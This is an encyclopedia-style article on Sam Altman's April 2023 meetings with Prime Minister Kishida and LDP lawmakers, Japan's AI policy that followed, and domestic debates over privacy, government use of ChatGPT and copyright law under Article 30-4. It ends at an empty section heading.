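# Sam Altman's April 2023 visit to Tokyo and Japan's response to OpenAI

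## The meetings of 10 April 2023

On 10 April 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the American artificial intelligence company OpenAI, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo. Altman also spoke with lawmakers at the headquarters of Kishida's ruling Liberal Democratic Party. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT less than five months earlier. Altman told reporters that the company was considering opening an office in Japan. On 1 June Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data.

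### ChatGPT and the technology behind it

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that responds to typed questions and instructions in fluent text, on 30 November 2022. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, described ChatGPT to a Japanese government council on economic policy in a paper of 29 March 2023. Matsuo (2023) wrote that it had passed 100 million users in two months, faster than any software before it, and that people could use it to translate, summarise, write computer code or brainstorm.

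The program runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. A model's training data is the text, images and other material it learns from. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct fragment more likely next time. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times and then tune the model for a purpose. Matsuo explained that ChatGPT was a version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5, tuned for conversation. Such models perform better as developers make them larger, which helps explain the size of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Matsuo put that investment at one trillion yen. He had already introduced large language models to the council in March 2022, well before ChatGPT existed.

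Much of ChatGPT's training text comes from the internet and includes information about people who have never used ChatGPT. A finished model does not store that information as separate records that an engineer could look up and correct. It also generates likely text rather than retrieving checked facts, so its output can include false statements about real people. Privacy regulators took up both problems within months of ChatGPT's launch.

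### The pause letter, Italy's order and Japan's G7 year

*OpenAI's Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (ETCentric, 2023) recounts that in March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and other technology leaders signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The letter had no legal force, but on 30 March Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in Italy while it investigated possible breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law.

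Japanese officials followed the Italian case closely. The Cabinet Office's *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応*, which summarises foreign privacy regulators' responses to ChatGPT, gives the chronology. The Garante held talks with OpenAI on 5 April and again on 11 April, the day after Altman's meetings in Tokyo. On 12 April it published the corrective measures it wanted and indicated that it could lift the suspension if OpenAI acted by 30 April. It lifted the suspension on 28 April, although OpenAI had not yet met all its demands.

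| The Garante's demand of 12 April | OpenAI's position on 28 April |
|---|---|
| Explain online how ChatGPT processes data and what rights people have, and show this before sign-up | Done: a public notice for users and non-users, and a fuller privacy policy open to read before sign-up |
| Base the use of users' personal data for training on consent or on "legitimate interest" | Done: OpenAI chose legitimate interest and let people opt out |
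| Give people, including non-users, tools to correct or erase false personal data and to object to its use | Partly by substitute: erasure on request and an opt-out form for people in Europe, but no correction, which OpenAI called impossible for the time being |
| Add an age gate at once, and submit a plan in May for an age-verification system by the end of September | Age gate in place; verification system outstanding |
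| Tell the public through the internet, television, radio and other media, by 15 May, that training uses personal data | Outstanding |

OpenAI could stop a false statement from appearing but could not correct it, because the technology does not store statements as entries that can be rewritten. The Garante accepted erasure instead, which its demand had allowed where correction was impossible, and kept its investigation open.

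Other authorities acted at about the same time. Britain's regulator published advice for developers of generative AI on 3 April, and Canada's privacy regulator announced an investigation the next day. On 13 April, Spain's regulator announced its own investigation, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set up a task force on ChatGPT. Little of this was settled when the Tokyo meetings took place on 10 April. *Japanese government tests ChatGPT for website updates* (The Decoder, 2023) reported that day that Altman had promised the Italian regulator improvements during a video call, and that nobody outside the talks knew exactly what those improvements were.

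Japan mattered in this argument beyond its own market because in 2023 it held the rotating chair of the Group of Seven (G7), the forum of large advanced democracies. It was to host the group's digital ministers on 29 and 30 April, and Kishida was to host the leaders in Hiroshima in May. Taro Kono, the minister in charge of Japan's digital transformation, said on 7 April that he wanted the digital ministers to discuss ChatGPT and agree a common G7 message. OpenAI, which was under investigation in Europe, therefore had good reason to want a hearing in Tokyo that spring, though no report of the visit quotes Altman citing this as a motive.

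### The meeting with Kishida

Komiya and Sugiyama (2023), reporting for Reuters, and Todaii's *「ChatGPT」のCEO はじめて日本* (2023), a Japanese news item for language learners, both described the visit as Altman's first international trip since the launch of ChatGPT. On 30 March, Altman had announced on Twitter that he would tour 17 cities, including Tokyo, in May and June. The April meetings came before that tour, though ETCentric treated them as part of it. Asia Business Daily's *'Father of ChatGPT' who met Japanese Prime Minister Kishida* gave the tour dates and added that the foreign press had not reported how the April visit came about.

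Kishida had already encountered ChatGPT in parliament. On 29 March, the day of Matsuo's paper, the lawmaker Kazuma Nakatani asked him a ChatGPT-written question about Covid-19 policy, then displayed the chatbot's answer beside Kishida's. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Visits Japan As Its Government Embraces ChatGPT* (2023), Kishida good-humouredly insisted that his answer was better.

The government set out its position on 10 April before Altman met the prime minister. Hirokazu Matsuno, the chief cabinet secretary and the government's main spokesman, held a regular morning press conference, which the Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists as *Press Conference by Chief Cabinet Secretary Matsuno* (2023). An early version of the Reuters story, which Aaj News ran as *Japan eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida* (2023), places Matsuno's remarks on ChatGPT shortly before the meeting.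 Matsuno said the government would consider using such tools if it could resolve its concerns about privacy and security. Asked about Italy, he said only that Japan was aware of what other countries were doing. The government's conditional interest in ChatGPT therefore did not result from Altman's meeting with Kishida that day.

Altman and Kishida then met at the prime minister's official residence, where Altman also spoke to reporters. He said they had discussed "the upsides of this technology and how to mitigate the downsides" and that the prime minister had shown interest. The Taipei Times added that they had talked about how to be thoughtful about the risks. Altman praised how quickly people in Japan had taken up ChatGPT and claimed more than a million daily users there, but he did not explain how OpenAI had arrived at that figure. He also said that OpenAI wanted to make its models better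 for the Japanese language and culture.

That last aim addressed a practical weakness. Models learn most about whatever fills their training data, and English dominates the text available online. A system that writes well in English may write stiffer or less accurate Japanese, or miss conventions that Japanese readers take for granted. Better Japanese would make ChatGPT more useful to the people Altman was trying to win over. It would also generally require more Japanese training data, which would make the questions Italy had raised about personal data more relevant to the company.

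Matsuno, speaking for the government, told reporters that Kishida and Altman had exchanged views on AI's technical progress, its merits, and its risks, including privacy and copyright infringement. Altman's published remarks named no particular risk. The two accounts are compatible, and some difference is to be expected between a visiting executive and a government spokesman. But Matsuno's summary is the only source for privacy having come up, and neither he nor Altman disclosed what Altman had said about it. When the privacy regulator wrote to OpenAI in June, the public had no record of any assurance from this meeting against which to judge the company.

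### The meeting at party headquarters

Altman's other appointment, just after he saw the prime minister, was at LDP headquarters. By long custom, the party's policy committees examine bills and major policies before the cabinet adopts them, so a lawmaker without a government post can shape a law at an early stage.

For AI, the party's Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, which the LDP had set up on 3 February 2023, did that early work. Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, chaired it, though some accounts attach the team to Takuya Hirai, a former digital minister. Hirai, also a member of the House, headed the Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, the larger party body to which the team belonged. An LDP news item of May 2023, which nishio (2023) reproduced in *AI web3 White Paper*, gives both men's titles. It also reports that the party's policy council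 approved the team's proposals, which made them party policy, and that the team delivered them to Kishida on 9 May, though this did not make them government policy.

The lawmakers who met Altman on 10 April are harder to identify. Komiya and Sugiyama mention the meeting in a single sentence and name no lawmaker. The project team's later account, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), mentions dialogue with Altman during the preceding year but gives no date for it. Taira and Hirai are the most likely hosts because they held the relevant posts, but that does not prove they attended, and the international reports of the day do not settle whether they did.

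At party headquarters, Altman said he hoped that Japan, as a geopolitical power, would play a part both in adopting AI and in making the rules for it. His remarks at the prime minister's residence had mostly been about improving the product for Japanese users. Now he was inviting Japanese politicians to help write the international rules under which his own company would work, less than three weeks before Japan was to host the G7's digital ministers. He also presented a list of offers to the lawmakers.

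It is also uncertain what time of day the party meeting took place. Aaj News carried a version of the Reuters story that includes Altman's remarks to the press after he met Kishida, but not the party meeting or Matsuno's summary of the talks. Komiya and Sugiyama's fuller version includes both. This suggests that the party meeting came after the one with Kishida, although Reuters may just have been slow to add it.

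### What Altman promised and what he floated

Newspapers reported that OpenAI might open a Japanese office, but they differed on how firm the idea was. Komiya and Sugiyama wrote that Altman was "considering" one. Aaj News and the Taipei Times wrote that the company was "looking at" opening one, and Aaj News quoted Altman as using those words. Reports that cited the Japanese agency Kyodo used firmer wording. Asharq Al-Awsat wrote in *ChatGPT Founder Considers Expansion into Japan* that the company "plans to open" an office, although the headline used the weaker "considers". The Indian agency ANI wrote "planning".

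Some of the firmer wording came from retelling. The trade publication Verdict cited Reuters for its account of the talks but wrote that OpenAI "is planning" an office and called this an announcement. Kyodo's wording may have a better basis, since its reporters may have heard Altman directly and judged that he meant it. The only words any report quotes from him about the office are "looking at opening an office", which commit the company to very little. None of these reports gives an opening date, a number of staff or a budget.

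Altman's other statements were even less specific. He said OpenAI would work to make its models as good as possible in Japanese, but set no standard for judging this. The business newspaper Nikkei reported that he was willing to work with the Japanese government to protect users' privacy. ETCentric, which quoted Nikkei, described this as a vow to collaborate on privacy and data protection, but the accompanying quotation from Altman is his remark about upsides and downsides, which contains no vow.

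The government made no firmer commitment in return. Matsuno spoke of evaluating the technology but announced no purchase, trial or change in the law that day.

Altman told reporters, "We'll be back soon," and this was the first of his predictions to come true. On 12 June he was in Tokyo again, answering students' questions at Keio University, as the Inquirer reported in *OpenAI CEO says 'optimistic' on global AI coordination* (2023). By then the privacy regulator had issued its warning. The office did not follow until 2024, when OpenAI chose Tokyo as its first location in Asia.

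## Why the ruling party wanted OpenAI, and what came of the offers

The Liberal Democratic Party had worked out what it wanted from foreign AI companies before Altman arrived. Its AI project team held seven hearings between 3 February and 23 March 2023, and by 30 March it had a full draft of *AI ホワイトペーパー* (AI White Paper, 2023), the party's proposals for a new national AI strategy. The draft opens with the shock of ChatGPT's launch and includes an annex listing the people the team had consulted.

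The witnesses included officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency, Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, and executives from the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks and from Stability AI, known for its image generator. Matsuo told the lawmakers that large language models could affect almost all white-collar work. On 17 March Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary gave a presentation on ChatGPT and the two companies behind it. Microsoft had a large stake in ChatGPT as an investor in OpenAI. The list of witnesses does not include OpenAI or the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), the privacy regulator that warned OpenAI in June.

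The Liberal Democratic Party's final summary, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), followed on 13 April, three days after Altman's visit, and repeats the draft's recommendations almost word for word. In one of the few changes, it asks for AI developers to be supplied with "Japan-related data" rather than "Japanese-language data". The new wording better fits the draft's complaint that foreign image generators drew Japanese scenes badly, which is not a problem of language, so the change need not reflect the offer about Japanese data that Altman reportedly made at the party meeting. The party's strategy already favoured companies like Altman's, and his visit changed little in it.

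He may also have known what it contained. The draft is stamped "strictly confidential", but *AI White Paper* (Sanbe, 2023), a notice on a law firm's website, announced the draft's publication on 30 March and pointed readers to the full text. Hiroyuki Sanbe, a partner at the firm, belonged to the working group that helped the team write the draft. OpenAI therefore had eleven days to read the party's requests before Altman met the lawmakers, though there is no evidence that anyone at the company did.

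### The case for using foreign models

The team started from the view that Japan had fallen behind. The Swiss business school IMD had ranked the country 29th of 63 for digital competitiveness in September 2022, and last on some measures, including the use of data. Japanese authors accounted for 1.5 per cent of papers submitted to a leading computer vision conference, against 45 per cent for authors in China and 21 per cent for those in the United States. About 21 per cent of Japanese companies had adopted AI, compared with 44 per cent of American ones. The United States had announced US$2.6 billion for shared computing power and data, and Britain £900 million for supercomputing.

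The government's planning worried the lawmakers too. Officials had updated a national AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022, but for 2023 they planned only a chapter on AI in a broader innovation strategy. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES, drawing on Japan's Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun, reported that the party had set up the project team because it feared the government was moving too slowly. It described a shift in control of AI policy from the ministries to the politicians. The DIGITIMES report mistakenly presents several of the team's witnesses as members, but the White Paper supports its main point. The team asked for a new national strategy and a single body to direct AI policy.

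The experts whom the Liberal Democratic Party team consulted agreed that Japan would struggle to produce a competitive foundation model in the short term using only domestic resources. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The main obstacle was computing power. Research cited in the White Paper found that the performance of such models improves dramatically once training reaches somewhere between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and few organisations anywhere could supply that much computing. A single training run could also take months, and a good model needs repeated attempts. DIGITIMES estimated that entering the market would take more than ten years and cost 100 billion yen, more than Japanese companies could afford without public money.

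The team therefore recommended that Japanese companies and researchers build products on overseas models, or in partnership with their developers, and learn the technology by using it. Meanwhile, the government would keep funding basic research so that the country retained some ability to build models itself. There was also a commercial argument for building products, since DIGITIMES's figures showed that applications and services brought in 50 to 60 per cent of the AI industry's revenue, and the underlying models only 10 to 30 per cent.

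Akihisa Shiozaki, the lawmaker who ran the team's secretariat, restated the policy that summer while discussing the idea of a "Japanese ChatGPT". A CNET Japan headline, which nishio reproduced in machine translation, quotes him as saying that Japan would not build the "Battleship Yamato" again. The Yamato was one of the two largest battleships ever built, and American aircraft sank it in 1945. Shiozaki presumably meant that Japan should not spend a fortune on a national showpiece that newer technology would soon overtake.

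The plan's weakness was that it would make Japan dependent on American developers. The team itself expected developers with the most money, data and talent to keep pulling ahead, and every Japanese product built on an American model would add to the American developer's lead. Domestic research was supposed to offset this, but the White Paper gave no figure for its funding.

### What the party wanted the state to do

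The team saw Japanese data as something the country could offer. It argued that if foreign models learned too little about Japan, they would work badly there and the economy would suffer. It asked the government to supply suitable data to both domestic and foreign developers, convert public records into a form models could use, and lead the creation of a large, structured corpus of Japanese text. It also considered the medical records built up under Japan's universal health insurance a national strength, but one that was underused because the records were in incompatible formats. Medical history is sensitive personal information under Japanese privacy law, but none of the team's recommendations dealt with what personal data developers could collect for training.

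The Liberal Democratic Party also wanted the state to be an early customer. It called for several pilot projects to start immediately, and suggested that officials use AI to draft ministers' answers to parliamentary questions, help write legislation, prepare minutes, check application forms and answer the public's questions about regulations. The lawmakers expected this to encourage local governments and private companies to take similar risks. They also wanted public schools to teach AI literacy, and wanted guidance soon on whether pupils could use large language models, which might broaden how children learned but might also do their homework for them.

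### The case for binding rules

The Liberal Democratic Party team also argued that Japan might need stricter law. Since 2019 the government had relied on soft law, meaning non-binding guidelines and standards, and on existing statutes for sectors such as medicine and transport. It had not considered hard law, or binding rules, for AI in general. The team wrote that the rapid spread of foundation models had undermined the assumptions behind this approach, and asked the government to study measures, including legislation, in three areas.

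- Serious violations of human rights: the team's examples of risks to people included crime, state surveillance, invasions of privacy and the exploitation of children or disabled people.
- National security: military use, cyberattacks, disinformation, the loss of data and technology to other countries, and foreign AI products with hidden intelligence functions.
- Interference in democracy: foreign meddling in elections, deepfakes of politicians, and floods of AI-written comments on proposed laws.

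The reasoning was partly commercial. The leading models came mainly from American and European platforms, and AI products would increasingly cross borders. The team warned that Japan's AI market could become isolated if its rules departed too far from those of Europe and the United States, and that the risks of a completely different system would eventually outweigh the benefits. The lawmakers who wanted to use OpenAI's models were therefore also arguing for Japan to bring its rules closer to those of the places where regulation was advancing fastest.

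Nearly all the listed risks begin with a person, a company or a state using AI to do harm. The team did not list or discuss loss of human control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people operating it. It asked for a study of where binding rules might be needed rather than proposing a bill, which left the government free to conclude that guidelines were enough.

### The seven offers

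Altman reportedly made seven offers at party headquarters. They are less well documented than the rest of the visit. Reuters listed none of them, and the reported list has no named lawmaker or published text behind it, so exactly what Altman promised is uncertain. Five of the reported offers can still be compared with what the party had already requested.

| Altman's reported offer | Closest point in the draft of 30 March |
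|---|---|
| Give Japanese data more weight | Raise the share of Japan-related training data in domestic and foreign models |
| Keep sensitive data in Japan | No direct request, but the loss of data abroad appears as a security risk |
| Give Japan early access to new features | Build applications on overseas models; no request for early access |
| Train young people | Teach AI literacy in public schools and support young researchers |
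| Establish a local presence | Form partnerships with overseas developers |

The offers match the White Paper closely enough to explain why the lawmakers would have liked them. But OpenAI may not have written them in response to it, since a company entering the Japanese market would probably have proposed much the same things anyway. Altman spoke publicly that day about an office and, according to the Taipei Times, expanded Japanese-language services, which at least partly corroborates two of the five offers.

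### What OpenAI delivered

The clearest result was OpenAI's Tokyo office, which the company announced on 14 April 2024, a year and four days after the meetings. OpenAI promised to work with the Japanese government, local businesses and research institutions. In the same announcement, it introduced a version of GPT-4 optimised for Japanese, which fulfilled Altman's public promise to improve the company's models in the language. It is harder to judge whether this also fulfilled the reported offer on data, since developers can improve a model's Japanese through later tuning without increasing the share of Japanese material in its original training.

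OpenAI's work with the government took longer. In October 2025 the Digital Agency, which leads the government's use of information technology, announced a collaboration with the company on "Government AI". The Japan Times reported that the agency would give its staff access to OpenAI's models and was considering jointly developing an application for administrative work. Other agencies could start using such services as early as fiscal 2026, once the systems met a required level of security. That requirement protects government information but is not a commitment to keep sensitive data in Japan.

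The agency provides these tools through Gennai, the government's own AI platform. According to the Cabinet Secretariat, the government is extending AI use through Gennai to 180,000 public employees, the largest deployment in the country. That figure covers the whole programme, so it does not show how many employees use OpenAI's models, or how often. Even so, Gennai is close to what the project team wanted in 2023 when it asked the state to become an early customer.

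There is less evidence of results from the offer to train young people. Japan's education ministry published slides on OpenAI's tools (MEXT, 2026) that describe practical AI classes at Uwajima Higashi High School. Pupils there tested customised versions of ChatGPT as a study aid in 2025, and used its study mode and writing workspace to prepare presentations in 2026. The slides show that ChatGPT reached a Japanese classroom, but they are little evidence of whether OpenAI kept its 2023 promise, because they describe classes at one school that began in 2018, with image generation and self-driving cars. OpenAI's *AI in Japan* (2025), a set of policy proposals released that October, also discusses education, but it makes recommendations to Japan rather than reporting on training the company had provided.

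In May 2026, Japan got something resembling privileged access to OpenAI's models, for cybersecurity. Hwang, citing Reuters, wrote that OpenAI had given Japanese financial institutions access to GPT-5.5 to defend against cyberattacks. Nikkei had reported earlier that Japan's three largest banks were expected to get OpenAI's latest models. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama called the access a major advance after meeting Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Tokyo. DigitalToday's *Japan digital minister warns of AI colony* reported that during the same visit OpenAI also proposed a specialised system, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to the government and private companies. These steps came three years after the party meeting and responded to a threat that had barely come up in 2023, so they only loosely match the original offer.

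In December 2025 the Liberal Democratic Party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) called for a much stronger AI Safety Institute, the Japanese public body that evaluates AI systems. The party wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to test their most advanced models before release, a request that does not appear in its 2023 recommendations. The institute would rely on other organisations for some of the technical work at first and build up its own capacity later. It would also seek cooperation agreements with the major developers. OpenAI and the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation in May 2026. The memorandum gave Japan a formal channel to the company on safety, but it fell far short of the routine testing before release that the party had proposed.

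### From "AI-friendly" to "AI sovereignty"

The party's 2024 white paper set the goal of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. That goal left room for AI legislation. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the party began considering such legislation early that year in light of developments in the European Union and the United States. Parliament passed an AI law in 2025. The goal still gave priority to attracting AI development and spreading AI use, and a foreign company opening a Tokyo office suited it well.

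The tone had changed by May 2026. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) said that Japan must not let other countries control the foundations of its AI, namely semiconductors, computing power, data and electricity, and should avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". It called this goal "AI sovereignty" and defined it as having enough control and bargaining power to keep essential systems running, with alternatives available if a supplier failed or withdrew.

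The lawmakers were still not planning a Japanese ChatGPT. They rejected what they called "Made-in-Japan fundamentalism" and thought self-sufficiency at every level unrealistic. Kwaak (2026), in *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*, reported that Shiozaki made the same point in January, saying Japan was not trying to compete head-on with OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude and wanted local models with specialised uses to complement them. Since 2023, the party had added a distinction between kinds of use. Private companies could use the best technology in the world for general purposes, but the state had to be able to choose and replace its suppliers in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research.

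Gennai, OpenAI's largest opening in the Japanese government, operates in public administration, an area where the party now wants to limit dependence. The government can use OpenAI's models and still limit its dependence if it can move Gennai's work to another developer's models without much disruption. That becomes harder if officials build their procedures around tools that only OpenAI supplies. The joint development that the Digital Agency was considering in 2025 could lead to either outcome.

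The Liberal Democratic Party lawmakers also judged their own record generously, crediting the earlier white papers with policy changes that included a government AI council, more computing power, business guidelines and the 2025 law. The institutions exist, but the lag that had alarmed the project team in 2023 remained, as the lawmakers acknowledged. The government's AI plan of July 2026 said more bluntly that by 2025 the gap between Japan and other growing countries had widened in both AI use and private investment (Cabinet Office, 2026). DigitalToday put American investment in AI research from 2019 to 2023 at about US$329 billion, China's at US$133 billion and Japan's at US$10 billion.

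By April 2026, the party's proposals at least included money. Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, citing Kyodo, reported that month that the party wanted to spend 1 trillion yen on AI for science and technology and train more than 3,000 experts. Three years earlier, Matsuo had given the same figure for Microsoft's investment in OpenAI alone.

The Liberal Democratic Party's new white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), names finance, along with defence and public administration, as a strategic national domain for AI. The Japanese text is dated 19 May. Ten days later, Japanese financial institutions were reported to be turning to OpenAI for help with their cyber defences.

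## Objections and caution inside Japan

Ministers were more cautious about ChatGPT than the lawmakers who wrote the Liberal Democratic Party's AI strategy, and critics outside the government were more cautious still. Most critics objected to generative AI in general or to how quickly Japan was adopting it. Few people, if any, publicly criticised Altman's visit or Kishida's decision to receive him.

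### Doubts in the ministries

The privacy and security condition that Matsuno set on 10 April applied to officials' own use of ChatGPT. He hoped AI would lighten their workload, but said the government first had to deal with problems such as data breaches. An official who pastes a confidential document into a chatbot sends it to the company that runs the chatbot.

Reuters reported that Taro Kono, the digital minister, expected AI to "greatly contribute" to reforming how officials work. But he thought public offices would struggle to adopt ChatGPT soon because it produces falsehoods.

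In April, the agriculture ministry planned to use ChatGPT to help update online manuals for people applying for subsidies and public assistance. The Decoder described this as the first such test in central government and noted that the ministry would give ChatGPT only publicly available information, which avoided Matsuno's concern. In The Yomiuri Shimbun's *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage* (2023), a ministry official said the manuals were revised thousands of times a year, counting minor changes. Kono's objection still applied because an error in a manual could mislead an applicant, so staff would have to check the text.

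Economy minister Yasutoshi Nishimura became more guarded about AI within days. On 11 April, the day after Altman's visit, he advocated using ChatGPT actively. By 21 April he was calling AI a powerful supplement to officials' work but saying that humans had to produce the final answers.

The government then set up an AI Strategy Team to coordinate the ministries. The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, citing the Yomiuri, linked this to the ministries' growing interest in ChatGPT and to worries about accuracy and confidential information. Hideki Murai, a special adviser to Kishida, chaired the 25-minute first meeting on 24 April. According to the team's minutes, *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), the officials discussed precautions for ministries and confirmed an approach based on the government's existing security rules. An official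 from the PPC's secretariat attended, giving the privacy regulator a place it had lacked in the party's hearings.

### Tottori's ban

Local governments disagreed more openly about ChatGPT. On 20 April, Yokosuka, a city south of Tokyo, became the first in Japan to try it. Staff used it to draft bulletins, summarise meetings and correct documents. The city forbade them to enter confidential or personal information, and chose settings that prevented outside parties from reusing what staff typed. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Yokosuka officially adopted the system on 5 June, after the trial showed that it saved working time.

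On the day Yokosuka's trial began, Shinji Hirai, governor of the rural prefecture of Tottori, told reporters that his staff could no longer access ChatGPT from their office computers. The block covered about 5,500 machines, including those of the police and the board of education, according to *This is Japan*, which was retelling a Japanese newspaper report. Hirai argued that officials had to listen to residents and use their own judgement, whereas AI could draw only on past and current data. If machine-generated words became the prefecture's policy and its answers to the assembly, he said, "it means we'll have abandoned democracy".

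Hirai's objection was about who should govern, so more accurate software would not fully resolve it. The city of Fujioka was planning a trial of the uses he opposed, in which ChatGPT would help form policy and prepare answers to council members.

Tottori's restrictions were narrower than a full ban. The prefecture already used AI to answer routine questions, transcribe meetings and read printed text. In June, Hirai and other local leaders explained in a petition to the national government, *国の施策等に関する提案・要望書* (2023), that staff could not use generative AI for assembly answers, budgets or important policies. Tottori planned to allow limited use elsewhere from mid-July. In the petition, the leaders asked the government to set rules soon, covering both use and regulation.

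Tottori also set up a study group under Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor at Keio University. By April 2024, when the prefecture presented the resulting "digital ethics principles", it was regulating AI rather than barring it. The principles require people to take responsibility for decisions rather than rely on AI output alone, and require officials to tell residents when an answer has used AI.

*Japan's Prefectural Governments Adopting or Trialing ChatGPT for Work Purposes* reported that 25 of the 47 prefectures were adopting or trialing ChatGPT by August 2023, 22 of them only as a trial. The count came from a website about ChatGPT run by an AI company. Tokyo was opening ChatGPT to about 50,000 employees.

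### Universities and the Diet

Universities mainly worried that students would hand in work they had not done themselves. The University of Tokyo told students in a notice of 3 April that they could not produce reports with generative AI alone; the city of Kashima (鹿嶋市) quoted the notice in guidelines for its own staff. Sophia University banned AI in papers and reports unless teachers gave permission. Tohoku University considered having students write reports in the classroom.

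Okayama University's president, Nasu (2023), warned of leaked personal information and false reports in *On the Use of Generative AI by University Faculty and Staff*, but called foreign bans "extreme". IEICE (2023), a professional society for engineers, opposed unthinkingly halting generative AI research, but told researchers to check whether their training data raised legal or ethical issues.

The best-known opposition intervention in the Diet, Japan's parliament, criticized Prime Minister Kishida rather than ChatGPT. In March, Kazuma Nakatani of the Constitutional Democratic Party compared the chatbot's answer with Kishida's and called the chatbot's "more sincere and focused". Yamamoto, the Keio professor, took the use of AI in parliament more seriously and warned that it "could effectively take over legislative power".

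Kishida faced a more substantial challenge on 3 April, a week before he met Altman, when he was asked about AI and copyright in an upper house committee. He acknowledged suggestions that some issues remained unresolved.

### Article 30-4 and the copyright dispute

The copyright dispute centred on Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the Diet added in 2018. The article lets anyone use a copyrighted work without permission, by any method and as far as necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. It names data analysis as one such purpose. A proviso excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the type of work and how it is used. The government's 2023 intellectual property plan (知的財産推進計画2023) reproduces this wording in its material on generative AI.

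The law rests on the idea that people pay for a novel or a film to enjoy it. A computer that extracts patterns from a novel does not enjoy it, so the author supposedly loses no sale. Lawmakers therefore saw no need to let copyright owners refuse or to exclude commercial developers. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association contrasted this with the law in Europe in its *Opinion on the Use of News Content by Generative AI* (2023). Copyright owners in the European Union could refuse commercial use, and Britain's exception covered only non-commercial research.

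Article 30-4 does not make everything a model produces legal. According to JST's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), a person who publishes or sells an AI-generated image infringes copyright if the image is similar to an existing work and derives from it. Someone could infringe unknowingly and, in some cases, face criminal penalties. A developer could therefore train a model lawfully and leave its users with the legal risk.

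The newspaper publishers argued that the Diet had not understood what it was allowing. In 2018 the government wanted to encourage Japanese search engines and said little about AI, so copyright owners did not expect machines to compete with them. That is a good reason to reconsider the law, but it does not change what the law allows. The law's proviso gives more support to their commercial argument. Newspapers already sold article databases and had recently begun selling data for AI development, so a developer that copied the same articles for free could damage an existing market.

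By November the association wanted the law changed. In *ＡＩ時代における知的財産権に関する意見* (2023), it asked for a right to refuse AI training, or at least a system requiring permission. It also disputed the claim that training is not for enjoyment, arguing that developers build generative AI to satisfy people's intellectual and emotional wants.

Artists began campaigning before the publishers issued their opinion. According to Mondaq's summary of a Yomiuri report of 29 April 2023, a group of creators told a government official that unlicensed training was harming their work. The report described Japan's rules as widely considered the loosest among advanced nations. CBR reported that 30 illustrators were demanding protective legislation, partly because of Mimic, a Japanese service that generated pictures in the style of art that users uploaded.

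Performers feared losing work as well as control over their image. At a press conference on 8 May, an actor described how a film-maker could scan a performer in a few days and then change the performer's age or sex, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Protect the Entertainment Industry from AI"... Japanese Entertainers Appeal to Government*. Arts Workers Japan, which organised the event, also appealed to the Agency for Cultural Affairs. The group's director, Megumi Morisaki, told the agency that AI's advance "impacts our livelihood", Otaku USA Magazine reported.

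An online survey in May 2023 drew nearly 27,000 responses from illustrators, photographers, writers and others. The Japan Times (2023) reported that 93.8 per cent worried about copyright infringement and 58.5 per cent about losing their jobs. Worried people were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may overstate concern in these professions. Some respondents said clients had already ended their contracts, in one case because AI could make pictures instantly.

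In August four associations representing magazines, photographers, book publishers and newspapers issued a joint statement, *生成ＡＩに関する共同声明* (2023). They complained that the proviso was unclear and that the law did not forbid training on pirated copies.

The government responded by explaining existing law. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* says that experts began work in July 2023 on a "General Understanding" of how the Copyright Act applied to AI, so that people would not have to wait for court rulings. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* attributes the guidance to the news media's serious concerns. The guidance clarified Article 30-4 but did not give copyright owners the right of refusal that the newspapers wanted.

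The publishers were still asking for consent two years later. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) urged developers to respect robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner does not want data-collecting programs to visit. In a presentation to a government panel in April 2026, the association complained that some of these programs ignored the file or hid their identity. It also argued that developers had little reason to pay for articles they could take for free. Three national newspapers, the Yomiuri, Asahi and Nikkei, had sued the AI search company Perplexity, not OpenAI, in August 2025.

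The government responded next with a draft code asking developers to disclose how they collect training data and to avoid pirate sites. Under certain conditions, a rights holder preparing a lawsuit could also ask whether a model's training data included a particular work. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reported that the code would cover foreign companies serving Japan, but would be non-binding and carry no penalties. Companies that did not comply would only have to explain why. The newspaper association welcomed the code but doubted that foreign developers would follow it, and asked for legislation if they did not.

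### Dependence on foreign suppliers

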